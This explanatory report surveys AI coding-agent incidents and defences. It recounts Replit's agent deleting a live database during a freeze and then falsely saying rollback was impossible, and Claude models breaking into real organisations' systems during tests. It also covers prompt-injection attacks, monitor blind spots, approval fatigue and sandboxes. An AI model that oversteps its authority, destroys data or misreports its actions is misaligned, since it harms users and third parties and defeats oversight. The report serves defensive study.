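In July 2025, an attacker put malicious code into a public release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that runs inside VS Code. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, attributes the incident to inappropriate permissions on a GitHub access token in the extension's build pipeline. The attacker used the token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and the pipeline automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

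The bulletin does not describe the code's purpose, but Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) says the planted commands were intended to delete users' files and the servers and storage they rented in the cloud. The official description of the flaw, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, adds that the code was designed to call Amazon Q's command-line agent. The attacker apparently meant each victim's own agent to do the deleting. A month later, the malicious Nx packages used agents in a similar way, but only to search for files.

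The attack failed because a syntax error stopped the code from working. AWS inspected the code and concluded that it had not changed any service or customer environment. AWS had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the code had gone out in a public extension, so outsiders could examine it too. The company replaced the token, released a clean version and told customers to remove version 1.84.0, including any modified copies.

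Nothing in Amazon's release process stopped the code, so customers escaped damage because of the attacker's mistake. What would have happened without the mistake is less clear. The model might have refused, as Claude sometimes did in the Nx attack, and an order to wipe a computer is more plainly hostile than a request to list files.

### The Replit database

A few days before Amazon's bulletin, an agent deleted a live database with no attacker involved. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build applications by describing them. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, because the agent still had the access it needed to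 delete the data.

When Lemkin asked the agent what had happened, it replied that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries returned nothing. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is generated text and may not describe the real cause, though Fortune treats this one as an admission.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not use Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his post, which LatestLY reproduced. The Stack quotes a description of the feature that explicitly includes database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account sooner. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

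Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing code. Separate databases would also hinder an attacker, because they limit what the agent can reach regardless of why it misbehaves.

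A few days later, the software engineer Vanlightly came across a similar case. Gemini CLI had deleted files belonging to Anurag Gupta, who was only trying the tool out.

### Claude models that entered real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment had left it connected.

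In two of the cases, the models altered other people's data or settings.

- Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its fictional target without success. It then found a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded its users' records, modified some of them and deleted an account. It stopped when the company's server ceased responding.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and seven later attempts to give up also failed. Eventually it broke into an outside organisation's computer, gained an administrator's access and changed the settings to make the computer easier to get into.

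In one of the other two cases, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed. In the other, an internal research model placed a remote-control script on a company's system, then recognised that the company was real and stopped. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected in the first three cases, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, similarly argued in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the lessons were mainly about containment. Anthropic withdrew its initial view in September and now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

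The company based this on experiments that reran the models from points in the original records and changed their inputs. Opus 4.7 continued to interact with the real company's system in about 69% of unmodified reruns. When the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23%, and almost all of the remaining interaction was reading. A direct note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. The model could evidently respond to a lack of permission, but it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

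Mythos 5 did worse. Other copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence separately, judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and the researchers' experiments show that the models also behaved badly once isolation failed. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, because these models were instructed to attack something and the usual safeguards were off. That is plausible, but Anthropic was assessing its own product. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

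In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still did so roughly 30% of the time.

### Attack, accident and misconduct

In an attack, an outsider chooses the harm and uses the agent to cause it, as the person who tampered with Amazon Q tried to do. In an accident, nobody intends the harm and the agent makes an ordinary mistake, as Opus 4.6 did with the network address. In misconduct, the agent exceeds its authority without an outsider steering it, even though it has enough information to recognise the limit. Opus 4.7 did this when it attacked a company even though its reasoning had identified the company as real. The term "misconduct" does not imply malice or consciousness.

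The Replit case is harder to classify as misconduct or an accident. The agent broke an explicit rule by deleting a database during a freeze, but it may have lost track of the rule or failed to predict what its command would do, and either would be closer to an accident. The agent's own explanation is too unreliable to show which happened.

| Case | Cause | Access that made it possible | What limited the damage |
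|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | An outside attacker | An over-broad GitHub token, then users' own files and cloud accounts | A syntax error |
| Replit | The agent, despite a freeze | Permission to delete live data | A working rollback |
| Opus 4.6 and its test target | A mistake by the agent | Control of network settings | The target was part of the test |
| Opus 4.7 and the real company | The agent, beyond its authority | An unintended internet connection | The company's server ceased responding |

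An agent with permission to delete a live database might do so because its user asked, by mistake, or because a stranger planted an instruction in a bug report. Removing the permission prevents all three, so the company does not have to predict which will happen. After a deletion, the company may not be able to tell which one happened, because the database's log could show the same command from the same account in every case.

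How much damage to expect depends partly on whether the cause is an accident or an attack. An accident usually damages whatever the agent was working on and leaves the backups intact. An attacker can look for the most valuable data, target the backups too, and try another method if the first fails. A company that recovered easily from an agent's mistake could therefore be badly unprepared for an attack. Better training can make an agent's mistakes and misconduct rarer, and may make the agent harder to mislead, but it does not stop attackers from trying.

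### What changes with industrial equipment

Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the pumps in a water treatment plant. Mistakes in these systems can injure people, and restoring files from a backup does not undo physical effects, such as the loss of water through a valve that an agent wrongly opened.

Industrial systems are also fragile. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that unexpected traffic or commands can disrupt them, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service. Operators often delay updates because installing them can require stopping the equipment.

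CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published with eight US and foreign partners, advises companies that want to use AI in systems that control physical equipment. It lists prompt injection among the risks and warns of consequences for physical safety. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because they can invent plausible but false information.

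The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. They warn that when an AI system directly influences equipment, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them." A user can often stop an agent on an office computer and undo its last few changes, but a chemical process keeps running while the operator works out what went wrong.

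CISA also recommends sending data out of the industrial network for the AI system to analyse, without giving that system standing access back in. Suppose a model predicts when a generator will need repair. Under this arrangement, an attacker who hijacked the model could not send the generator a command, but could make the model produce false advice, and an engineer who believed that advice might shut down a healthy machine. CISA therefore suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses.

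If the AI system fails or someone tampers with it, the equipment should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control depends on staff knowing how to run the plant by hand, and the agencies worry that people who rely on AI will lose that skill. They also advise operators to record a "known good state" so that staff can tell when something has changed and when to restore from a backup.

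These measures are all voluntary. Human approval is a weak check if the person approving has no independent information or too little time. Separating networks is a stronger protection because it does not depend on anyone noticing an attack.

CISA says language models in these companies typically run on business networks, while simpler predictive models run closer to the equipment. Language models may move closer to it too. Anthropic is previewing a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices, with research laboratories and manufacturers as its first users. But an attacker may not need to reach the equipment to interrupt operations. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down a major US fuel pipeline after criminals encrypted data on its business computers.

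### Has a hijacked agent disrupted industrial equipment?

As of late October 2026, no hijacked agent was publicly known to have disrupted industrial equipment. In the closest public cases, the attackers used their own AI tools.

In January 2026, an intruder broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how the intruder had Anthropic's Claude explore the network. Claude found a server that connected the office systems to the industrial ones and identified it as a valuable target, although the intruder had shown no earlier interest in such equipment. Claude then tried many passwords but failed to get in. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the industrial systems, and says it has not seen AI autonomously disrupting infrastructure in real attacks. This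 statement is more credible because a company that sells security has little reason to play down the threat.

NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an August advisory from five US agencies, concerns controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery in factories and utilities. Attackers have been using AI to write scripts that can read and change the memory of Siemens models, and disguising the scripts as monitoring tools. The agencies think the attackers are studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, and reports no confirmed destructive attacks. Among other precautions, the agencies tell owners to compare the software on their controllers with a trusted copy, which could reveal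 changes that had gone unnoticed.

Laboratory results suggest that AI agents could do more than attackers have so far done with them. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that agents tested by the consulting firm Booz Allen met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. In one case, they went from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The firm ran these tests in an isolated laboratory, so the results are weak evidence of how often the agents would succeed in a working plant with people watching.

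The security company Frenos tested only how well AI models plan attacks. Sabin reports that three of the ten models produced a successful attack plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others, which Frenos also considered among the most advanced, did so in 18% to 32%. Frenos did not name any of the models, so others cannot easily check the results.

Neither company tested whether an outsider could hijack an agent that a plant already uses. No such attack is known, perhaps mostly because few plants let a language model control anything. An operator attacked this way also might not recognise the attack or make it public.

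## Why tools built to catch intruders often miss a hijacked agent

An office with a full set of security products might not recognise that someone had hijacked its agent, just as a water plant's operator might not. Published data suggest that these products raise alarms about agents so often, and about so much harmless work, that analysts could easily overlook the one about a real attack. Some security companies conclude instead that ordinary tools cannot detect a hijacked agent. Most of these tools predate agents and were built to find people and programs that do not belong, whereas a hijacked agent does belong.

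### What each tool looks for

A firewall allows or refuses connections according to rules about where the traffic comes from, where it is going and what kind it is. For example, a company might let its staff open most websites but refuse connections that start outside. A coding agent constantly contacts its model's maker, GitHub and npm, so the firewall has to let that traffic through, and encryption usually hides the contents. Canale and Soulis (2026) add in *Detecting Shadow AI* that a tool on the network can detect a connection to an AI service but not the program that opened it, so it can't distinguish an approved application from a script an employee wrote.

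Antivirus software compares files with known malware, and many products also treat programs that few other computers have run as suspicious. This works well against a credential stealer that has already infected other people's computers. But a sentence planted in a README is only text, and the shell that an agent uses to act on it is part of the operating system, so antivirus software may flag neither.

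Endpoint detection records which programs start which others, what files they open and where they connect, then applies rules to that record. A classic rule checks for a document editor starting a shell, because editing a document rarely requires one. Some rules block the action, while others only log it. Alerts go to the company's security analysts, who decide which ones to investigate. Endpoint detection has the best chance of detecting a hijacked agent because it can record the commands the agent runs.

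### The case for expecting failure

The argument that these tools will miss a hijacked agent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Security tools look for signs of an outsider.
2. A hijacked agent is a program the company has approved, and it uses valid credentials.
3. The commands it runs also occur in ordinary work.
4. Therefore, a single event does not reveal whose purpose it serves.

The premise about outsiders is true of firewalls and antivirus software, but only partly true of endpoint detection. A rule against decrypting saved passwords applies to any program, whoever started it. Security companies had to write such rules because intruders increasingly log in with stolen credentials and use software already on the machine. The security company CrowdStrike found no malware in 82% of the attacks it detected in 2025, according to *AI 編碼工具觸發端點資安規則 恐模糊正常與惡意行為界線* (葉, 2026).

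Analysts still rely on the assumption about outsiders when they interpret an alert. Fishbein (2026) explains in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* that suspicious activity on a computer without its user's knowledge used to mean that an attacker had probably taken over the machine. Now the user's own agent may be responsible, and analysts have to determine whether it is before they can investigate whether an attacker has taken over the machine.

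The premise about approval has exceptions too. Many companies do not know which agents their staff use. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's estimate that security teams see only about a third of the AI in their organisations. Approving an agent also doesn't mean approving whatever it downloads. In the attempt that Forever Security reported, the planted file contained instructions for the agent to install a package already known to be malicious, which a list of known malware is enough to catch. The premise holds best when an agent does harm using only the access and software it already has, as when Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database.

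### Harmless agents that set off alarms

The best evidence is for the premise that an agent's commands also occur in ordinary work. In July 2026, the security company Sophos published *When AI agents look like attackers*, an analysis of seven days of data from its endpoint software on Windows. The analysis covers rules triggered by coding agents or by programs the agents had started. It counts the computers on which each kind of rule acted, so one busy agent could not distort the results.

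Among the rules that block an action, 56.2% of the hits were for access to credentials and 28.8% were for running suspicious code. Among the rules that only record an action, 38.5% of the hits were for behaviour associated with hiding from security tools and 34.0% were for behaviour associated with an attacker's remote control of a computer. The agents made network connections and started other programs in ways that resemble both kinds of behaviour.

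Sophos does not consider the activity malicious, and its examples show how ordinary work can look like an attack.

- A popular set of skills lets Claude Code operate a web browser. To do so, it decrypted data that the browser had saved, and a rule against credential theft blocked it. This rule produced 42.6% of the blocked attempts to reach credentials.
- Codex tried to download Python from its official website with a tool built into Windows. Sophos's software blocked several attempts, so Codex switched to another built-in tool, and the software blocked that as well. Intruders also try one tool after another.
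- Cursor tried to place a script in the folder of programs that Windows runs at startup. Attackers use this folder for persistence. The file's name suggested an ordinary application, but Sophos could not confirm what the script was for.

These percentages show the types of alarm that agents cause, not the number. Sophos does not say how many computers it studied or what share of them raised an alarm, and it says the change is "not large yet". The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026) notes that the data come from one company's customers in one week. Sophos sells the software, so it has an interest in presenting false alarms as proof that its rules work.

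Even so, Sophos's rules, one of them more than five years old, detected what agents were doing. This contradicts a claim by Chris Corde, chief product officer of the rival company SentinelOne, who said of agents in October 2026 that "you can't actually see them with traditional EDRs", meaning endpoint detection products (Alspach, 2026, *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*). Corde has a better case if he means that these products cannot show what the user asked for or how the agent decided what to do.

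### How many of the alarms are real

Fishbein's study gives the totals that Sophos leaves out. It comes from Intezer, which sells automated handling of security alerts, and covers about 16.9 million alerts from the company's customers. Only around 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, involved AI, but the monthly number of these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

Intezer classed 94.1% of the alerts that involved AI as noise and 5.8% as real risks without an attack, such as an agent running with its approval prompts switched off. Only 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were real attacks. None of these was a hijacked agent, and most were fraudulent emails that used the names of AI companies as bait.

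The labels on the alerts were little help. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all alerts marked critical because a developer's coding agent triggered it while setting up its working environment. At several companies, the genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop application set off a ransomware warning.

The study cannot rule out that an agent was hijacked at these companies, because it includes only activity that raised an alert. It would also miss an attack that Intezer wrongly classed as noise. Intezer's automated system closed 81.7% of the AI alerts without showing them to a person and passed only 5.4% to an analyst.

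Security teams have long had too many alerts to read. *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026), also written for Intezer, describes how they came to accept ignoring the least severe ones. Agents trigger even more alerts. If a company relaxes a rule because agents keep setting it off, the rule may no longer catch an attacker who does the same thing.

Fishbein recommends adjusting the noisiest rules first. Sophos agrees that some rules need adjusting but would keep others as they are, because decrypting a browser's passwords is dangerous no matter who does it. That distinction seems right, since a warning about an installer with Anthropic's valid signature protects nobody, while an agent that reads every saved password creates a risk even when its user meant no harm.

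### From separate alarms to a sequence

Looking at several events together might reveal whose purpose they serve when a single event cannot. Analysts at the security company Elastic tried this in July 2026 on a software developer's Mac that had been setting off alerts for days. On July 20, their software flagged programs for private network connections. The next day, a script that contacted an outside server triggered another rule, and on July 22, alerts about programs started by AI tools surged. Each alert had a plausible innocent explanation.

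On July 23, the analysts reached the same computer through two separate searches. One began with an internet address that had a poor reputation, and the other with a group of related alerts, including one for an AI tool that was setting up persistence. The analysts then put the events in order. A Claude Code session with fewer approval prompts than usual had logged in to a web application at a temporary public address and fetched figures on spending and advertising. It also opened a tunnel, a connection that makes a program on a laptop reachable from the internet. Finally, it set the tunnel to restart automatically and another program to check on it every minute.

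No single rule covered the whole sequence, so the alarms were useful mainly because someone connected them. Elastic still could not tell whether an intruder was building a lasting way into the computer or the developer had asked Claude Code to make a private dashboard accessible from elsewhere. The second explanation would account for the advertising figures, the login and the wish to keep the connection running. Some of the status messages were in Cyrillic script, which might make an analyst suspect Russian hackers, but many honest developers write in Russian.

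The argument's conclusion therefore holds, and the Elastic case extends it by showing that even a long sequence of actions may not reveal whose purpose it serves. Elastic's account includes neither the request that started the session nor an explanation from the developer, either of which could have settled the question quickly.

Security software can sometimes prevent harm without determining why an agent acted. In another case that Elastic reviewed, endpoint software blocked a Cursor agent's attempt to copy decrypted passwords from a Mac's password store. The block would have protected those passwords whether the agent was following its user, a planted instruction or its own bad judgement. Elastic advises analysts not to dismiss serious alerts just because a trusted agent triggered them.

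### Why most alarms about a rare attack are false

A detector can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's agents run 10,000 sessions and an attacker hijacks one. The company's detector catches 95% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. On average, it would flag about 200 harmless sessions, and it would have a 95% chance of catching the hijacked one.

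| Session | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Harmless | about 200 | about 9,799 | 9,999 |

The company gets about 200 false alarms and at most one real one. The chance that a given alarm is real is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 199.98), or a little under 0.5%. If an analyst spends fifteen minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes about 50 hours. An analyst who has found nothing in the first 150 might reasonably start to skim the rest.

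Even if the detector caught every hijacked session, the chance that an alarm is real would rise only from 0.47% to 0.50%. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but for half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 10,500. That rate is roughly 200 times lower than the 2% in the example.

One way to get closer is to check each alarm again by another method. If a second check also kept 95% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones, about four false alarms would remain, and the chance that an alarm was real would rise to 18%. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Two rules that flag any reading of passwords will both flag the same harmless browser session, so the second check needs information the first one lacked.

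### Finding agents that nobody approved

In November 2026, Canale and Soulis studied the simpler problem of finding unapproved agents on company laptops, whether or not anyone had hijacked them. They argue that behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent, because every agent has a "behavioural twin", an otherwise identical program that communicates with some service other than an AI model. Both hold a connection open and run commands in a shell. A detector that uses only this behaviour must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin.

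The researchers tested this with 12 artificial agents, three other AI programs and nine harmless tasks, three of which closely resembled agents in the test. They repeated the test five times on one Windows computer. They compared two simple behavioural rules with their own free program, Agent Detector, which also identifies the service at the other end of the connection and checks for installed tools and settings.

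Both rules flagged all three twins and a routine installation of JavaScript software. Agent Detector flagged none of the harmless tasks and found all 12 agents in most of the runs. When the researchers repeated the test with an administrator's permissions, it found 11 of the 12.

Those results are from favourable conditions. The program looked for each agent within seconds of its start, when the evidence was fresh. In a separate test, the program scanned at random moments for an agent that worked on and off, and detected it in only 15 of 40 scans. Canale and Soulis had also corrected two of the program's rules after seeing earlier results from the same tests. They say the tests are too small to rank detectors, and that a trial across a real company should come next.

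Each scan takes about 0.15 seconds, so running the program hourly would use less than ten seconds of processor time per laptop per day. The program never records prompts or the contents of files, and it informs users instead of blocking their tools. But its hourly records of who is running an agent still affect users' privacy, because they gradually form a timeline of how each person works. Canale and Soulis think European employers should assume they need a formal privacy impact assessment. In France, companies with at least 50 employees would have to consult their works council before introducing the program.

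This solution fails against a hijacked agent because the agent is still the same program, run by the same user and connected to the same AI service. Identifying the service therefore cannot distinguish a hijacked agent from one doing ordinary work. Most real hijacks probably differ from ordinary work at some point, for example by sending files to an unfamiliar address. But when a hijacked agent runs the same commands it would run in ordinary work, the only difference is whether the user wanted them.

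### Adding the user's request to the record

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system Uber has built that records what the user wanted. A small program on each employee's computer reads the logs that Cursor, Cline and Claude Code keep and uses them to reconstruct each session, including the user's request, the agent's written reasoning, the tools it used and the results. If someone asks for a summary of a bug report and the agent then reads the keys for logging in to other computers and contacts an outside website, the mismatch is easy to see. Endpoint detection would record only the last two steps.

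ADR checks sessions in two stages, for much the same reason that the invented example has a second check. A language model first looks quickly at every session and sets aside the clearly harmless ones. A second model investigates the rest. Unlike the first model, it can read the source code of the tools the agent used, look up known attacks and consult the company's policies.

Li and colleagues tested ADR and three other detectors on 302 tasks based on Uber's experience, 42 of which were attacks.

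| Detector | Attacks caught (of 42) | False alarms (of 260) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | $0.024 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | $0.001 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | $0.012 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | $0.459 |

ADR did much better than the others, though its makers also wrote the test. The gap was smaller on AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection. ADR caught all 38 attacks and ALRPHFS caught 32, each with three false alarms among 55 harmless tasks.

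ADR missed a third of the attacks in its makers' own test. It caught only one of the five in which an agent abused permissions it legitimately held, and these five are the closest match to the argument about approved programs. Five attacks are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the result suggests that knowing the user's request does not always make the abuse obvious. ADR used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and current models might well do better.

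There were no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Uber's employees run more than 10,000 agent sessions a day, so that rate would mean around 115 false alarms daily.

Uber had been using ADR for over ten months, on more than 7,200 computers. Of the alerts its analysts reviewed, 49% were false, often because an agent had been working with a large, complicated codebase. Another 17% were real but harmless, mostly from Uber's own security testers. The remaining 34% were genuine problems.

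That is a far better ratio than one in 200, mainly because most of the genuine problems ADR found were passwords and keys that employees or their agents had exposed outside the company, which happens much more often than a hijack. The evidence about hijacked agents comes from an internal exercise and a re-creation of a known attack. ADR detected both, but Li and colleagues do not describe it catching a real attacker who had taken over an Uber agent.

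ADR's alerts can also come too late. It collects its records once an hour, and Uber found that exposed credentials had often left the company by the time an alert appeared. Uber therefore added a check that blocks passwords before the agent sends them to the model.

### What the fuller record costs

At the price in the test, checking 10,000 sessions a day would cost roughly $240 a day, or nearly $90,000 a year, before paying anyone to read the alerts. A check took 18.5 seconds on average. Dropping the quick first stage would raise the share of attacks caught from 67% to about 80%, but it would cost 29% more and produced two false alarms in the test. Uber chose the setting with fewer false alarms, which is sensible for a company with so many sessions.

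The loss of privacy is harder to measure. ADR has to read what people ask an agent, which Canale and Soulis designed their program never to do. Employees may tell an agent about a customer's complaint, a colleague's mistakes or their own health. Uber keeps the records for 13 months, removes passwords from them where it can, and restricts access to security staff. Its legal and privacy teams reviewed the system before deployment. The records would still be valuable to an intruder, and employees who know that someone may read their requests might switch from the approved agent to one the company cannot see.

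Recording requests also helps more with indirect prompt injection, where the user asked for one thing and the agent did another, than with attacks where an intruder gives the agent orders from the user's own account, as the Nx malware did. In those attacks, the agent's actions match the logged request, although the request itself may look odd.

### The comparison with a dishonest employee

Microsoft, which sells products for managing AI agents, calls them "insiders" in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, a post by Abdo (2026), one of its vice-presidents. Microsoft's warning also covers agents that cause harm without outside interference, according to Firoz in *Microsoft warns AI agents could pose insider security risks to businesses*, and the company recommends continuous monitoring and restricted access.

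A hijacked agent is hard to catch for the same reason as a bookkeeper who steals from an employer. The bookkeeper has a valid password and a good reason to open the accounts, and each fraudulent payment looks like an ordinary one. Employers rarely catch such a person from one payment, so they compare payments with invoices, look for patterns over months, and require a second person to approve large sums. Comparing an agent's actions with its user's request is much like comparing a payment with an invoice. Dishonest employees are also rare, so a company that looked into every unusual payment would mostly investigate honest people.

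In some ways an agent is easier to investigate than a human employee. The organization running it can record every step it takes, which few employees would tolerate, and can rerun a session with one document removed to see whether the agent behaves differently. Anthropic did something similar when it investigated its models' break-ins.

But looking for patterns over months works less well. A dishonest bookkeeper stays dishonest from week to week, whereas an agent may work normally all morning, read one planted sentence, do harm for three minutes and be normal again in its next session. Unusual behaviour is also harder to identify because an agent's ordinary work varies more than a bookkeeper's. The same agent might repair a website and reorganise a database on the same day.

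A better comparison for indirect prompt injection is an honest employee who receives a forged message from the boss and pays a false invoice. Watching that employee for signs of dishonesty would reveal nothing, so it is more useful to trace where the instruction came from. Investigators can often do this by checking the session log for the file or web page the agent read just before its behavior changed. They also have to find and remove the planted text because the agent, unlike the employee, who will probably be more careful next time, may open the same file again and follow the same instruction.

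## Approval, isolation and narrower permissions

Investigators usually find a planted instruction after an agent has followed it. Other defences work earlier, by letting a person or a second AI system refuse a command or by limiting what the command can reach once it runs.

### Asking a person

When a command needs approval, the harness shows it to the user and waits. The user can usually allow it once, refuse it, or tell the harness to stop asking about commands of that kind. In principle, this can stop anything a misled model proposes. But as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, the user has to work out both what the command would do and whether the task calls for it. They may have to do this dozens of times a day.

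Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This is weak evidence that users are inattentive, because most requests are harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's optional automatic reviewer approves about 99% of requests.

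An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 testers to do coding work with an agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so programmers at work might do better. But that doesn't explain the fall, since the testers had just as little to lose at the start. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts, but the result fits the long-standing research finding that people notice browser warnings less the more often they see them.

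Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions much more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 70% of the 147 who knew of at least one incident or worrying practice said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and skim more prompts, so this difference is not evidence that awareness makes people careless. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved actions without close review.

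A careful user may also lack the information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The 0DIN attack on Claude Code used such a script.

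Users review plans more closely, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code submits for approval, though presumably many of those rejections are about how to build the software rather than safety. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that products tend to give the fullest information for plans and file edits, while a shell command usually appears as a single raw line. However, reviewing a plan can't protect the user from an instruction that the agent reads after the plan is approved.

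Approval prompts interrupt users, and many avoid them. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned the prompts off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox, which covers almost anything a programmer could write. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no restrictions.

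### Handing the decision to another model

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second AI system that answers approval prompts in the user's place. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first version of Anthropic's system, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read, so text planted in those files and pages can't reach it directly. A separate scan checks what the agent reads for planted instructions.

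In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved and let through six that a person had refused. Another 110 got past both. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, it did somewhat worse, missing 17%. In most of the cases it missed, it had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which does little harm because the agent can usually find another way.

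Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 scenarios tried ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Auto mode accounts for little of Claude's result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models without it. In OpenAI's own tests in April, its reviewer caught 99.3% of artificial injection attacks, so these rates evidently depend a good deal on who designs the attacks.

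The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test were developed against an older Claude model. Johann Rehberger's attack, designed for Opus 5, usually succeeded even with auto mode on. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewer and don't expect such systems to offer guarantees. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Automatic review is probably safer than review by a tired user, but attackers can practise against the reviewing model too.

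### Sandboxes for shell commands

Approval depends on someone judging a command correctly before it runs. A sandbox limits what the command can do while it runs, and the operating system enforces those limits even if approving the command was a mistake. If an approved setup script is malicious, a sandbox can still keep it from changing files outside the sandbox or contacting the attacker.

A sandbox needs to restrict both files and network connections, as Anthropic explained when it introduced sandboxing. A hijacked agent could send out the user's private keys if its network connections weren't restricted, and even if they were, it could get around that limit by altering a file outside the sandbox unless file access was restricted too.

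Codex has its sandbox on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands on the user's computer have no network access and can change files only in the project folder and temporary folders. In one snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, so approving the rest by hand would have meant 720 prompts.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and on Windows it runs only inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. When the sandbox is working, commands can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and they need approval to access each new website. But they can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords, unless the user blocks those files. Anthropic states this plainly in its documentation, but users might not expect it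 from a sandbox.

Both products also prevent sandboxed commands from changing the agent's own settings files. This blocks an easy way to gain persistence, in which a command plants an instruction for the harness to follow next time.

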